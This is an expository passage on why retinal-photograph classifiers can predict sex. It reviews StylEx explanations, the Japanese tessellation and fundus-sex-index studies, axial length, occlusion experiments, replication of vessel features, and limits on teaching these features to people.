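Predicting sex from retinal photographs is a harder case because doctors have no sign like exudates to start from. Lang and colleagues used StylEx to examine a classifier that had an AUC of 0.94 on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The classifier was more likely to predict "male" when the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were more visible. The panel said this was the opposite of what earlier research had suggested, and proposed that the men and women in the dataset might differ in pigmentation or in axial length, the eye's length from front to back.

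The conflict with earlier research may be smaller than it seems. The studies the panel cites mainly measured the thickness of the choroid, but how visible its vessels are also depends on the pigment in front of them. In the paper's discussion, the group describes what appears to be the same attribute as more pigmentation in eyes predicted to be female, and says this is consistent with some of those studies.

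A Japanese group had already measured something similar in real photographs. In *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) examined 112 healthy volunteers. They measured the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. They also measured tessellation, the pattern that appears when the large choroidal vessels show through, using the share of red in the colour:

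$$\text{TFI} = \frac{R}{R+G+B}$$

An area with average red, green and blue values of 150, 75 and 25 has a tessellation fundus index (TFI) of 0.60. The index measures redness rather than the vessels themselves, so a camera with a warmer colour balance would also raise it.

Tessellation around the disc was stronger in the men, as it was in the StylEx edits. This makes it less likely that the difference is an artifact of StylEx's generator or exists only in the UK Biobank. A regression combining the measurements identified sex correctly for 77.9 per cent of the volunteers. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements on one small dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

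A larger study answers part of this objection. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) report that the same approach was right 80.4 per cent of the time in people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima, but only 63.2 per cent of the time in children aged eight and a half. The area around the disc was greener in females in all three age groups.

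The National Institute for Informatics (2023) in Tokyo trained networks on 131,031 Japanese fundus images and reports higher accuracy than this, at 92.0 per cent, with an AUC of 0.971. The accuracy figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that the measured features are only part of what distinguishes the sexes.

### Eye length and body height

The Kumejima data also help assess the panel's suggestion about axial length. Eyes averaged 23.71 mm long in the 838 men and 23.28 mm in the 815 women. Longer eyes tend to have more tessellation, so this difference could help explain why choroidal vessels are more visible in men. But the difference is only about half a standard deviation. If eye lengths follow a normal distribution, someone who always picked the longer of two eyes as the man's would be right about 64 per cent of the time, far below the 94 per cent implied by the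 StylEx classifier's AUC.

Yamashita and colleagues also looked within each sex. Their regression gives each eye a fundus sex index from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine), and they compared this index with axial length and body height:

| Correlation of the index with | Everyone | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body height | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Axial length | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

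Across the whole group, height correlates more strongly with the index than axial length does, but only because men are taller and have lower index values. Within each sex, height has almost no correlation with the index, while axial length remains correlated but accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. This evidence about the StylEx attribute is indirect because the index combines 42 measurements. A direct test would compare the visibility of choroidal vessels in UK Biobank men and women whose eyes have the same length.

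Even if axial length explained the attribute, it might not be a confounder. If men generally have longer eyes, visible choroidal vessels are a real but indirect sign of sex and should help to predict it in other datasets. But if the men in one dataset happened to be more short-sighted than the women, the classifier would be relying on a chance difference in who was recruited, and the sign would mislead an ophthalmologist about other patients.

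Researchers can reduce such accidents by matching the groups. For their 2025 study of diabetic retinopathy, Delavari and colleagues selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity and severity of disease.

### A difference that one network could do without

A feature can differ between the sexes even if a particular classifier does not use it. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter replying to the Japanese study of the same title, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network on UK Biobank photographs. Before training, they subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which increases the contrast of the vessels but removes much of the colour difference between eyes. After this step, they could no longer find the colour difference that Yamashita and colleagues had reported, but the network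 still identified sex correctly for 82.9 per cent of the test photographs.

The network's predictions for processed and unprocessed photographs overlapped little. Dieck and colleagues take this as evidence that colour contains information about sex, though their network had little access to it.

To find out what their own network used, the group moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80 per cent of them, and covering the centre of the macula in about half. The group then tested several explanations:

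- **Size and position.** They marked the fovea and the disc by hand in 15,000 photographs. The sizes of the marked areas and the distance between them overlapped too much between the sexes to separate them.
- **Vessel angles.** The vessels leaving the disc differed in angle between men and women. The group used the angle between two veins on the side nearest the nose, which tends to be narrower in women, to teach people.
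- **Inactive X chromosomes.** Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell, and this could leave a patchy pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and should lack the pattern, yet the network classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female.

The last result shows that the network does not need such a pattern to predict "female", but it could still use one when it is present. The evidence on the vessel angles is also incomplete. The angles differ between the sexes and lie in an area that affects the network's predictions, but that area also contains the disc and everything around it. Changing only the angles in real photographs would be a better test, though difficult without a generator.

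### Fourteen measurements, repeated

The 2023 study by Delavari and colleagues did the most careful repeat measurements, using only eyes without visible disease. Of their 14 hypotheses, nine passed the first round. The table gives seven of these nine, with the difference between men and women in standard deviations:

| Men compared with women | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
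|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

The five confirmed differences shrank to about a third of their original size on average, as often happens when researchers select the clearest results from a small sample. Without the second set of photographs, the group would have reported a larger optic disc as one of the strongest signs.

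The evidence for the five features is also somewhat weaker than it looks. The 500 photographs came from 367 people, so many people appear twice, once for each eye, but the analysis counts each photograph separately. The reported $p$-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the results for vessel branches, nodes and the darker ring would remain significant, but those for vessel length and the upper outer quarter would not. The dataset did not record ethnicity, so the group could not check whether pigmentation accounts for the darker ring.

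The darker ring may be the same difference the other groups found. Delavari and colleagues measured brightness in greyscale, which depends mostly on green, and the Japanese group found less green around the disc in men. StylEx's more visible choroidal vessels could produce both results. Measuring all three features in the same photographs would show whether they occur together.

Delavari and colleagues did not test whether their network uses any of the five features. The network's scores for the same 500 photographs would be enough to check whether, among men alone, eyes with more vessel branches get higher "male" scores.

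### Differences too small to judge by eye

After measuring the features, Delavari and colleagues taught them to people in about 15 minutes, using a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists, who had started at chance level, then picked the man's photograph in 65.9 per cent of pairs. People with no experience of reading fundus photographs did just as well, with 66.2 per cent.

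This shows that people can learn to do better than chance, but not that the five features made the difference. If a measurement follows a normal distribution and the sexes differ by $d$ standard deviations, someone who measured it perfectly would choose correctly with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the number of nodes, with $d = 0.30$, this is only 58 per cent. Combining all five features would give about 65 per cent if they were independent of one another, but three of them describe the size of the same vessel network, so the true figure is probably lower. People judging by eye should do worse still.

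The participants may therefore have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the photographs in the test may have differed more than the 400 in the second set. A group that practised with feedback but was not told about the features would help distinguish between these explanations.

People in Dieck and colleagues' online quiz improved less. After a tutorial on features such as the vein angle and 50 practice photographs with feedback, about 200 participants averaged 54 per cent on 50 new photographs. The best scored around 70 per cent, and ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants. Judging a single photograph is harder than choosing between two. Under the usual statistical model for such tasks, 65.9 per cent on pairs corresponds to about 61 per cent on single photographs, so the harder task explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

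A classifier can use differences that are too small to help a person, because it can combine many of them. About 80 independent features, each separating the sexes by 0.30 standard deviations, would be needed to reach an AUC of 0.97. If a classifier worked this way, StylEx could accurately show an expert one of the features, and measurements could confirm it in real eyes, but the expert would still misclassify nearly as many new photographs as before.
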